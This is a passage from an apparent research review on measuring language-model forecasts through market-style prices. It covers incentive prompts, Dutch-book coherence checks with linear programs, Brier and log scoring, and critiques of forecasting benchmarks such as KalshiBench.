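A market-style prompt offers the model an imaginary reward. The effect of such rewards on forecasts is better documented than the effect of contracts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models answered 100 questions about events in December 2024, which came after their training data ended. The control was a plain question, and each of the other 37 prompts changed one thing about it.

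The table shows the incentive prompts with a few others for comparison. A positive change in the Brier score means the forecasts got worse.

| Change to the plain question | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Offer of a tip of up to $100 | 45.8% | 16.0 points | +0.006 |
| Mention of the Brier score | 45.3% | 14.8 points | +0.006 |
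| Forecast "extremely important to me personally and professionally" | 45.1% | 14.2 points | +0.004 |
| Forecast important to the user's career | 46.1% | 13.4 points | +0.004 |
| Model told it is a highly accurate forecaster | 45.3% | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Start from how often similar events happened | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason with Bayes' rule | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

Of the changes listed, only the instruction to use Bayes' rule had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the main analysis, and it made accuracy worse. The four incentive prompts all scored slightly worse than the plain question, but chance could easily explain the differences. The standard error is about 0.005, so the true effect of the tip could be anywhere from an improvement of about 0.005 to a worsening of about 0.017. Imaginary money is therefore unlikely to help much, at least for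 these models, which are now two years old.

The tip was also a badly designed incentive. It paid $100 for a forecast of 0 or 100 percent and $2 less for each percentage point away from the nearer of the two, falling to nothing at 50 percent. Read literally, this rewards extreme forecasts whether or not they are right. A model that put the Moon walk at 62 percent would earn $24, but it could earn $100 by claiming certainty. The forecasts did move 2.6 points further from 50 percent on average, but they stayed far from the extremes that would have earned the full tip.

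The trader role, rather than the money, may have caused that shift. Telling the model that it was a highly accurate forecaster moved its forecasts even further, by 3.7 points, but left accuracy almost unchanged. So a role can alter the estimates without any payoff, and comparing only Brier scores would miss the change. This is a reason to test the market prompt's trader role separately from its contract.

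In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested longer prompts. One of these, written by experienced human forecasters, contained a request for the odds of the event and the sentence "If it helps, imagine that you're taking a bet." This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant effect among the 18 longer prompts. The sentence about the bet may not have caused this, because the prompt also included instructions to rephrase the question, invent two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and combine everything into a final answer. Testing whether the sentence contributed would require a version of the prompt without it.

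Letting a model practice with a score may improve its calibration more than just mentioning a score. In *REHEARSE* (2025), models played scored rounds in which they stated their confidence and saw how it affected their score. This lowered the calibration error of their later answers by up to 0.727. But the results of those rounds stay in the model's input, so the method doesn't use a fresh session, and it measures an estimate that feedback has already corrected.

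### Fiction, order and praise

Asking a model to act as a trader with an imaginary account adds a little fiction to the prompt, and a longer fiction can make forecasts much worse. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, gave 12 models questions from Metaculus, 334 in the main set, with summaries of relevant news. Lu used one prompt to ask directly for a forecast and another to ask for a script, set on the day the question settled, in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script than with the direct prompt. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, for example, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

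Lu's script had to insist that the two forecasters never get things wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters regretted a mistake. That insistence invites confident predictions. In a market-style prompt, a trader names a fair price and doesn't have to be infallible, so the results are a reason to be wary of elaborate stories more than of contracts.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,880 prompts about medical, financial, educational and legal decisions. Each prompt stated either the probability of success, such as 60 percent, or the matching probability of failure, 40 percent, and asked whether to go ahead. Switching between the two changed the recommendation in 32.4 percent of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and the models switched between yes and no in only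 0.6 percent of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also measured a noise floor, using a subset of 32 scenarios and three models. Answers to the two wordings disagreed 34.3 percent of the time, while repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1 percent of the time. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the disagreement between wordings to 6.7 percent, while an instruction to look past the wording reduced it to 22.8 percent.

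These models gave advice about a known probability and did not estimate an unknown one, so the figures are not a basis for predicting how far a price would move. The remedy is still easy to adopt. The prompt can describe what both the YES and NO contracts pay before asking for the price of either, and half of the runs can describe NO first.

The evidence on praise is much weaker. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B mathematics problems and praised either caution or confident brevity, but did not record probabilities. With 24 runs per condition and the model set to reason at length, it got 19 answers right under praise for caution and 16 under praise for confidence, a gap of about one standard error. With less reasoning, it got 15 right under both. Across both settings, it made 4 confident mistakes under praise for caution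 and 8 under praise for confidence, which is suggestive, but the counts are small.

None of these studies varied who would read the forecast. An instruction to reassure a worried client could raise or lower the estimate, so the market prompt should not mention any audience with a stake in the answer.

### People who trade and state their beliefs

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with probabilities stated by human forecasters. In the study, 535 volunteers traded contracts on 113 geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Before each order went through, the trader had to state her probability for the event on a scale from 0 to 100. The volunteers received a fixed gift card for taking part, so neither their trades nor their stated probabilities earned them money directly.

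The researchers then compared the market price with a combination of the stated probabilities. The market price had a Brier score of 0.114, where lower is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The simple average of the stated probabilities scored 0.142. Using only the most recent fifth of them improved the score to 0.125, and giving more weight to people with good track records improved it to 0.109. A final step moved the combined probability p away from 0.5 with the formula p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 0.70 into 0.84. This improved the score to 0.105, slightly better than the market's, although the difference could be due to chance (p-value = .15).

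Averaging the combined probability with the market price also gave 0.105. The average beat the price alone by a significant margin and was better on 85 percent of the questions, so the stated probabilities contained information that the price did not reflect. They were most useful when settlement was months away, and the market did better just before settlement.

The study is a strong argument against assuming that bets reveal more than questions do, but it didn't test wording. The volunteers saw the market's current prices and were about to trade when they stated their probabilities. The market price also came from hundreds of people, whereas a model's price comes from a single model. Comparing each trader's order with her own stated probability is a closer parallel. Traders gave the two numbers within a minute of each other, but the correlation was only 0.66, and 16 percent of orders would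 have lost money if the trader's own probability was right.

Dana and colleagues suggest that an order and a stated probability are like two draws from the same person's judgement. Averaging any two noisy answers tends to improve accuracy, so a gain from averaging a model's price with its plain probability doesn't by itself show that the market wording helped. That average should be compared with the average of two plain answers from separate sessions. The market wording adds something only if the average that includes the price is more accurate.

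### Reading the result

Suppose the experiment finds a plain probability of 0.62 for the Moon assertion and a price of 0.55 for the YES contract. The price of the NO contract, from separate sessions, helps explain the difference. If the NO price is 0.45, the market wording seems to have lowered the estimate itself to 0.55. If the NO price is 0.31, both prices are 0.07 below the plain probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and the model probably kept its estimate but offered less than the contracts were worth, as a cautious or bargain-seeking buyer would.

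A difference between the two wordings' estimates doesn't show which is more accurate. To find out, the researcher needs enough assertions that were settled after the model's training ended to compare the Brier scores. If the plain probabilities are more accurate, the market wording has made the estimates worse, even if betting seems like a natural test of belief.

Finding no difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. With 200 assertions and a standard deviation of 0.10 among the differences, the standard error of the mean is 0.007, so an average difference of zero would rule out a general shift of more than about 1.4 percentage points. If the absolute differences are also no larger than the noise floor, the market wording is unnecessary for that model and kind of assertion. Agreement would show that the estimate is stable across the two wordings, but the model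 may have worked out a probability and copied it into the price.

None of these studies compares a language model's own fair price for real-world assertions with the plain probability it gives for the same assertions in separate sessions. Yamin and colleagues quote a price and ask for a probability, and Schoenegger and colleagues promise money without a contract. Todasco compared runs with and without bets, but didn't ask for probabilities. The blogger kosti came closest with a dice game, and found a huge gap between switch points and stated probabilities, but used older models, banned reasoning and tested only a single known chance. The missing experiment would need only 2,000 short replies for 200 assertions, two prompts and five runs of each.

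## Checking whether the prices are consistent with each other

The YES and NO prices can be inconsistent, and a researcher can detect this long before the Moon assertion settles. Suppose the model prices YES at 0.62 and, in a separate session, NO at 0.45. A counterparty sells the model one contract of each kind and collects 1.07. The two contracts together always pay 1 unit, so she keeps 0.07. If the prices were 0.62 and 0.31, she would buy both for 0.93 and again gain 0.07.

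The purchase works only if the model would also sell at the price it gives. A cautious buyer may offer low prices without being willing to sell at them. But the template asks for a price that applies to both buying and selling, so either kind of gap counts as a contradiction.

Some gaps are only noise. If single replies have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the researcher averages five runs for each contract, the sum of the two prices has a standard error of 0.063, so a sum of 1.07 for one assertion is unremarkable. An average sum of 1.07 over 200 assertions would be strong evidence that the prices are inconsistent, because the standard error falls to about 0.004.

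### Nested, combined and conditional assertions

Suppose the model prices a contract on a Moon walk before 2030 at 0.62 and one on a Moon walk before 2035 at 0.58. These prices are inconsistent because any walk before 2030 is also before 2035. The counterparty sells the earlier contract, buys the later one and gains 0.04. She gains another unit if the first walk happens between the two deadlines.

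Let A be the Moon assertion, priced at 0.62, and let B be "A spacecraft will bring rock from Mars to Earth by the same date", priced at 0.30. A coherent price for "A and B" lies between 0 and 0.30, and one for "A or B" between 0.62 and 0.92. These two prices must also sum to 0.92, because a contract on "A and B" plus one on "A or B" always pays the same total as a contract on A plus one on B. Each pair pays 0, 1 or 2 units, depending on how many of the two assertions are true.

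A conditional contract, "B if A", pays 1 unit if both are true and nothing if only A is true. If A is false, all trades are reversed. Its fair price is the probability of B given A, so multiplying it by the price of A should give the price of "A and B". Suppose the model prices "B if A" at 0.30 and "A and B" at 0.25. The product is 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.186, which makes "A and B" too expensive by 0.064. Three trades turn the excess into a certain gain:

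| Counterparty's trade | A false | Only A true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "A and B" at 0.25 | +0.250 | +0.250 | −0.750 |
| Buys "B if A" at 0.30 | 0 | −0.300 | +0.700 |
| Buys 0.3 of a contract on A at 0.62 | −0.186 | +0.114 | +0.114 |
| Total | +0.064 | +0.064 | +0.064 |

### The largest guaranteed profit

De Finetti proved that, for any finite list of assertions, a set of prices allows no Dutch book (a combination of bets that yields a sure profit) if and only if it agrees with some probability distribution over the ways the world could turn out. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why both directions of this theorem matter for testing models. If the prices allow no Dutch book, no other test of coherence can find a fault in the same answers.

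A computer can search all combinations of bets at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear limits. The researcher first lists the possible outcomes in enough detail that each one settles every assertion. With n assertions and m outcomes, the program finds

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

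Here

- pᵢ is the model's price for assertion i;
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if assertion i is true in outcome j, and 0 otherwise;
- bᵢ is the number of contracts on assertion i that the counterparty buys, or sells if it is negative.

The sum is her total gain in outcome j. The minimum is her gain in the worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over all the trades she could make, so the result is the largest profit she can guarantee. Without the limit on |bᵢ|, she could make any guaranteed profit as large as she liked by trading more contracts. Andrews and Sarkar call bᵢ a stake, but it is a number of contracts, not the money at risk. In the Moon example, she sells half a contract of each kind and gains (0.62 + 0.45 − 1)/2 = 0.035.

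The result is also a distance. Let π be a list of probabilities for the m outcomes, summing to 1. It gives assertion i the coherent price Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ, and the largest guaranteed profit equals

min over π of [ max over i of |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ| ].

The largest profit the counterparty can guarantee equals the distance the worst price has to move to make the whole set coherent. For the Moon, the nearest coherent prices are 0.585 and 0.415, each 0.035 away from the model's. Trades at coherent prices gain nothing on average, so the counterparty can earn at most the gap between the model's price and the coherent price on each contract. By the minimax theorem, some set of trades earns a profit equal to the largest gap.

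### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar applied this program to 15 models without offering them a bet. In the prompt, they described the model as "a probabilistic forecaster" and showed it a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation. They then asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They treated the stated probabilities as betting prices only in their analysis.

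Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session. In one particularly incoherent set of replies, the model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the model gave the combined range. At these prices, a counterparty who buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide range gains 0.0334/3 = 0.01113, whatever the stock does.

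The sample covered 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) between August and December 2025. About 95 percent of the 365,100 replies came from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers chose it for the detailed experiments partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. The guaranteed profit from its prices averaged 0.002067 per contract traded, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit reached 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

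GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B, so its worst price was typically about 0.20 away from any coherent set. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157, but the rankings by coherence and accuracy were very similar (rank correlation 0.9143). Some models may have been trained on data from the period, which could improve their Brier scores.

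The other experiments used GPT-OSS-120B alone:

- **Linked events.** Adding questions about two stocks together raised the profit by 0.0024. More questions can never lower it, though, so the researchers also compared sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, four joint probabilities had to add up to the probability of a single event. These sets had profits 0.001 higher for two stocks, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days.
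- **Grouping.** Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt reduced incoherence, while pairing events with looser logical ties increased it. With all 14 events in one prompt, incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding.
- **Averaging.** Averaging up to five replies before running the program helped only modestly, because 95 percent of answers were identical in all five runs.
- **Irrelevant context.** A note from the user saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" or expressing optimism about the stock had the largest effects, and such details could raise incoherence tenfold. Even a remark about having had coffee increased it significantly.

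The 70 percent note plausibly has its effect by pulling the model's answers toward 0.70. If each answer moves a tenth of the way, probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 become 0.628 and 0.412, which sum to 1.04 instead of 1. A price quoted in a trading prompt could pull answers toward it in the same way.

Showing the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but instructing it to count and adjust those frequencies itself made the forecasts much less coherent.

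### Ten rules and later accuracy

Stock returns have a tidy structure that most forecasting questions lack. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built related questions from ordinary ones, about politics or technology for example, and tested models from 2024. They asked about each question separately and plainly, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also measured profit differently. In their analysis, the counterparty trades with a market maker that moves its price as she buys or sells, so her profit has a limit even without a cap on contracts. If she moves a price from F to p, she gains ln(p/F) if the assertion is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it is false. For a YES price y and a NO price n, her largest guaranteed profit is

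−2 ln(√(y(1 − n)) + √((1 − y)n)).

Prices of 0.62 and 0.45 give a profit of 0.005, which passes their test because they count only profits of 0.01 or more as failures. Prices of 0.08 and 0.99 also sum to 1.07 but give a profit of 0.035, which fails. The logarithm penalizes errors near 0 and 1 heavily, so this measure suits rare events.

The table lists their ten rules, where P(B|A) is the probability of B given A. The failure rates are for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on questions from forecasting platforms. The last two columns give the correlation between average profit and Brier score across models and prompt styles. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

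| Rule | Failures, o1-mini | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within its limits | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies within its limits | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
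| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same product rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) = P(A\|B)P(B) + P(A\|not B)P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All rules together | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two product rules were the best guides to accuracy, possibly because they are hard to satisfy with evasive answers. A model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, but it breaks both product rules and the rule that splits "A or B" into two separate cases.

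These correlations come from at most 14 combinations of model and prompt style, and stronger models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for all ten rules together. Coherence is therefore useful for comparing forecasters on questions that won't settle for years, but it is weak evidence about any one forecast. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028 for such comparisons.

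Training for accuracy can improve coherence overall, but not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the same checks to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Guaranteed profits fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the "and" rule, but the model became less consistent on negation.

### Coherent prices can still be wrong

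A model that prices YES at 0.90 and NO at 0.10 for every assertion is perfectly coherent, because each pair of prices sums to 1, even if only half of the assertions are true. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of prices that are calibrated but incoherent. Half of a group of assertions are true, and a model prices YES at 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones, while pricing NO at 0.50 for all of them. The YES and NO prices are each perfectly calibrated, since half of the NO contracts pay, but every pair sums to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

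If YES and NO prices are inconsistent on average, they cannot both be calibrated. Suppose YES prices average 0.62 and NO prices average 0.45 over the same large group of assertions. These averages sum to 1.07, but the true frequencies sum to 1, so at least one average must be wrong. A researcher can establish this without knowing any outcomes. However, consistent averages don't show that the prices are calibrated, and Kato interprets a result of zero as "not refuted".

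Training a model to give coherent probabilities does not guarantee that they are accurate. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on simple factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its token probabilities. In two of four runs, the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell to chance. Some of the collapsed models gave 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but not with the facts. After Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on assertions with known answers, eight of ten runs met the paper's standard for stability.

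Coherence doesn't show that the prices are the model's beliefs either, as Andrews and Sarkar caution. A model could produce coherent prices by applying the rules of probability to a made-up number.

### One prompt or separate sessions

When a model prices both contracts in one session, it can write 0.62 for YES and subtract to get 0.38 for NO. The check then tests whether the model knows that the prices should sum to 1, not whether it would give compatible estimates if asked about each contract in a separate session.

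*From Prompts to Posteriors* asked models plainly for the probabilities of related future events, either in separate chats or in one conversation. In separate chats, almost every model broke each type of rule in more than half of the scenarios. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 in only one of 30. The paper attributes the difference to the lack of a lasting representation shared between chats, since the models could evidently apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers. The same explanation may apply to the near-perfect coherence that Andrews and Sarkar found with all 14 events in one prompt.

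Asking for forecasts together is reasonable for anyone who needs a usable set, but measuring whether the model's estimates already agree requires a separate session for each price. Andrews also recommends keeping the role the same within each set of questions, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. For the Moon assertion, every prompt should therefore keep the trader role and settlement rule and change only the contract.

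Comparing formats is still worthwhile as a separate test. Dragonevskiy compared yes-or-no questions in Russian with true-or-false questions in English, again using token probabilities. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a trader could guarantee an average profit of 0.064 per contract from the differences between the two formats, even though the model was nearly coherent on most checks within each one. Such comparisons also exposed errors in his software, including one that had inverted the answers. A market-style study could catch a similar mistake by adding the YES and NO prices. If the model prices YES at 0.62 and mistakenly gives that price again when asked about NO, the two recorded prices will sum to 1.24.

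### What repairing the answers changes

A researcher can replace incoherent prices with the nearest coherent ones, moving 0.62 and 0.45 to 0.585 and 0.415. This always lowers the pair's total Brier penalty, here from 0.3469 to 0.3445 if someone walks on the Moon and from 0.6869 to 0.6845 if nobody does. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved that, under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever happens.

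The guarantee applies to the total, not to each price. If someone walks on the Moon, the original YES price of 0.62 was better than the repaired 0.585. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5 percent at 0.50. The nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct.

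Yuan and colleagues tested ways to repair inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had web search and answered plain questions separately. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically summed to about 0.22 more or less than 1 (root mean square). Adjusting the probabilities to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8 percent. Averaging ten runs of the original question improved it by 6.6 percent. A second model, trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them, improved it by 9.3 percent and removed most of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from the evidence in the reasoning. Paleka and colleagues also repaired forecasts from GPT-4o mini, which became more coherent on the rules used for the repair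 but not reliably more accurate.

The choice of repair also affects the estimate. For the Moon prices, moving both by the same amount gives YES 0.585, dividing both by their sum gives 0.579, and using only the NO price gives 0.55. The model stated none of these YES prices. A study of the model's estimates should therefore test the original prices for coherence and publish any repaired price beside them, with the rule that produced it.

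## Scoring the estimates and comparing models

Coherent prices can be far from the truth, so a researcher also has to compare them with outcomes. The Moon assertion won't settle until 2030, but she can score the same model now on assertions with earlier deadlines.

### Two models and ten assertions

Suppose two models, A and B, price YES contracts on ten assertions, and only the first five turn out true. The table gives the Brier and logarithmic penalties for each price. The logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

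| Assertion | Outcome | A's price | A's Brier | A's log | B's price | B's Brier | B's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (each) | True | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 4 | True | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 5 | True | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| 6 | False | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| 7 | False | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
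| 8, 9, 10 (each) | False | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Average | | | 0.240 | 0.673 | | 0.1825 | 0.640 |

Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25 and 0.693. Model A barely improves on that, and model B beats A on both scores. A calibration table, which groups the assertions by price, favours A instead:

| Model | Price | Assertions | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
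| A | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A | 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The calibration error is therefore 0 for A and 0.15 for B. When every assertion in a group has the same price, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = C − I + o(1 − o).

C is the average squared difference between a group's price and its share of true assertions. I is the average squared difference between that share and o, the share of all assertions that are true, so it measures how well the model separates true assertions from false ones. For A the sum is 0 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.24, and for B it is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825. B scores better because its higher I much more than offsets its slightly worse calibration.

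Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If the researcher reads B's 0.95 as 0.80 and its 0.05 as 0.20, its Brier score improves to 0.16. No such relabelling can bring A's score below 0.24. She should fit the correction on one set of settled assertions and test it on another, because a correction fitted to ten outcomes will look better on those ten than on any others.

The two scores can rank the models differently. If B had answered 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its Brier score would be 0.196, still better than A's. Its logarithmic score would be 0.929, worse than always answering 0.5, because its two confident mistakes would each receive a penalty of 4.6. The researcher should therefore choose the main score before she sees the results. The logarithmic score makes sense if the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 matters to her.

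Ten assertions are too few to establish any of this about real models. Even if 0.95 were the right price, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one of five such assertions was false, so B's gap could easily be bad luck. Real models also use more than two prices, and researchers usually sort the prices into bands a tenth wide. Estimating a share of true assertions near 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 independent assertions in that band alone.

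### Making the comparison fair

A difference in scores reflects the models only if they answered the same questions from the same information. Metaculus nearly met this condition in early 2026 in a comparison of 65 forecasting programs, or bots, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*. Every bot used the same prompt, which told the model it was a professional forecaster in a job interview, supplied research and asked plainly for a probability. Most bots differed only in the language model, and a few in how they searched for news. Metaculus notes that a shared prompt may still suit some models better than others. Testing every model on several wordings would show whether it does.

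The researcher should then subtract one model's penalty from the other's for each assertion. In the invented example, B's average advantage is 0.0575, with a standard error of 0.103. The standard error would be 0.124 if the two sets of penalties were treated as unrelated. Pairing reduces it because some assertions are harder for all models, and subtraction removes part of that shared difficulty. Even with pairing, the researcher would need about 130 independent assertions like these for the advantage to reach twice its standard error.

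Assertions on the same topic aren't independent. One surprising election result can make a model's estimates wrong on ten contracts. Suppose 200 assertions fall into 20 topics of ten, and the differences between two models' penalties have a correlation of 0.3 within a topic. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the assertions were independent, so the 200 assertions carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each topic and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

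#### Answers the model may already have seen

If an assertion settled before a model's training cutoff, the outcome may be in its training data, so all the assertions should settle after the latest cutoff among the models. The models will still have different information, and Levy points out that a later cutoff is a known advantage in forecasting. Giving every model the same dated news summary reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

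Search tools can reveal the answers to past questions. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models news from before each question was created. Their search service sometimes ignored the date limit and returned later articles, including some that effectively gave the answer, and the researchers had to remove these articles. Even a small leak can matter when scores are close. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AIA Forecaster system scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median of expert forecasters, and its developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 3 percent of the questions, they could account for the whole lead. Recording forecasts before the events happen avoids this problem.

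#### Missing answers

Refusals can make a model's score look much better. If model B had refused to give estimates for assertions 5 and 6, its Brier score would drop from 0.1825 to 0.0025. Comparing the models only on the eight assertions that both answered would not help much, since A would score 0.21 on those. A report should therefore give the number of refusals beside each score, along with a second score that counts each missing answer as 0.5.

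### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) compares five models on Kalshi contracts. Nel drew 300 of the 1,531 contracts in the KalshiBench benchmark, choosing ones that settled after 1 October 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs. They cover 13 categories, mostly sports, politics and entertainment, and 40 percent settled YES. Nel kept at most two contracts from any recurring series to limit near-duplicates.

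The questions came from a market, but the prompt asked for a forecast instead of offering a trade. It told the model to act as an expert forecaster, gave it the question and its description, and asked for a yes or no answer. It then asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", from 0 to 100, and told it to be calibrated. The last three columns below come from the paper's detailed results. Average confidence is computed for the answer given the higher probability, so a 20 counts as 80.

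| Model | Correct | Brier score | Calibration error | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.433 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% |

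Always answering 40 percent, the base rate, would have scored 0.24, and only Claude did better. Nel concludes that the other four models were worse than uninformed guessing and that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

The counts of "no" answers cast doubt on both conclusions. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It almost certainly stated its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of YES, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Only 34 percent of the 104 contracts to which it gave 90 or more settled YES, as expected if many of those numbers accompanied a "no". The same confusion appears to affect DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen to a lesser degree, and Claude hardly at all.

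Average confidence is the same whichever way a model meant its numbers, so comparing it with the share of correct answers gives a sounder result. All five models were overconfident, Claude by 4.5 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 15 and Qwen by 16. This is a real fault, but much smaller than a calibration error of 0.395 suggests. The case against reasoning is also weak. Metaculus ran eight models on its own questions with more and less reasoning, and every model scored better with more.

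Kimi's results have another gap, because they cover only 292 of the 300 contracts and the paper doesn't explain why.

Karkar and Chopra's study has a similar flaw. In geopolitics, GPT-4.1 answered 88 percent of 25 questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of "yes" and had agreed with its answers, the squared error would have been at most 0.25 for each correct answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34. One of the paper's examples pairs "NO" with a confidence of 0.34, while another pairs it with 0.85. Asking only for the price of a YES contract makes this inconsistency less likely.

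### What a market price measures

Researchers often use human market prices as a reference. Levy treats the prices of heavily traded contracts as the best available approximation to the true probabilities. However, the economist Charles Manski argued in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) that a price need not even equal the traders' average belief.

Manski's traders are risk-neutral, have equal budgets and spend everything on whichever contract looks cheap. At a YES price of q, one unit of money buys 1/q YES contracts or 1/(1 − q) NO contracts. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so if a share s of the traders buys YES, the market balances when

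s/q = (1 − s)/(1 − q), which gives s = q.

A price of 0.62 therefore means only that 62 percent of the traders put the probability above 0.62. For a price q, their average belief could be anywhere from q² to 2q − q², which here is 0.38 to 0.86. For instance, if 62 percent believe the probability is 0.65 and the rest believe it is 0.10, the price is 0.62 although the average belief is 0.44.

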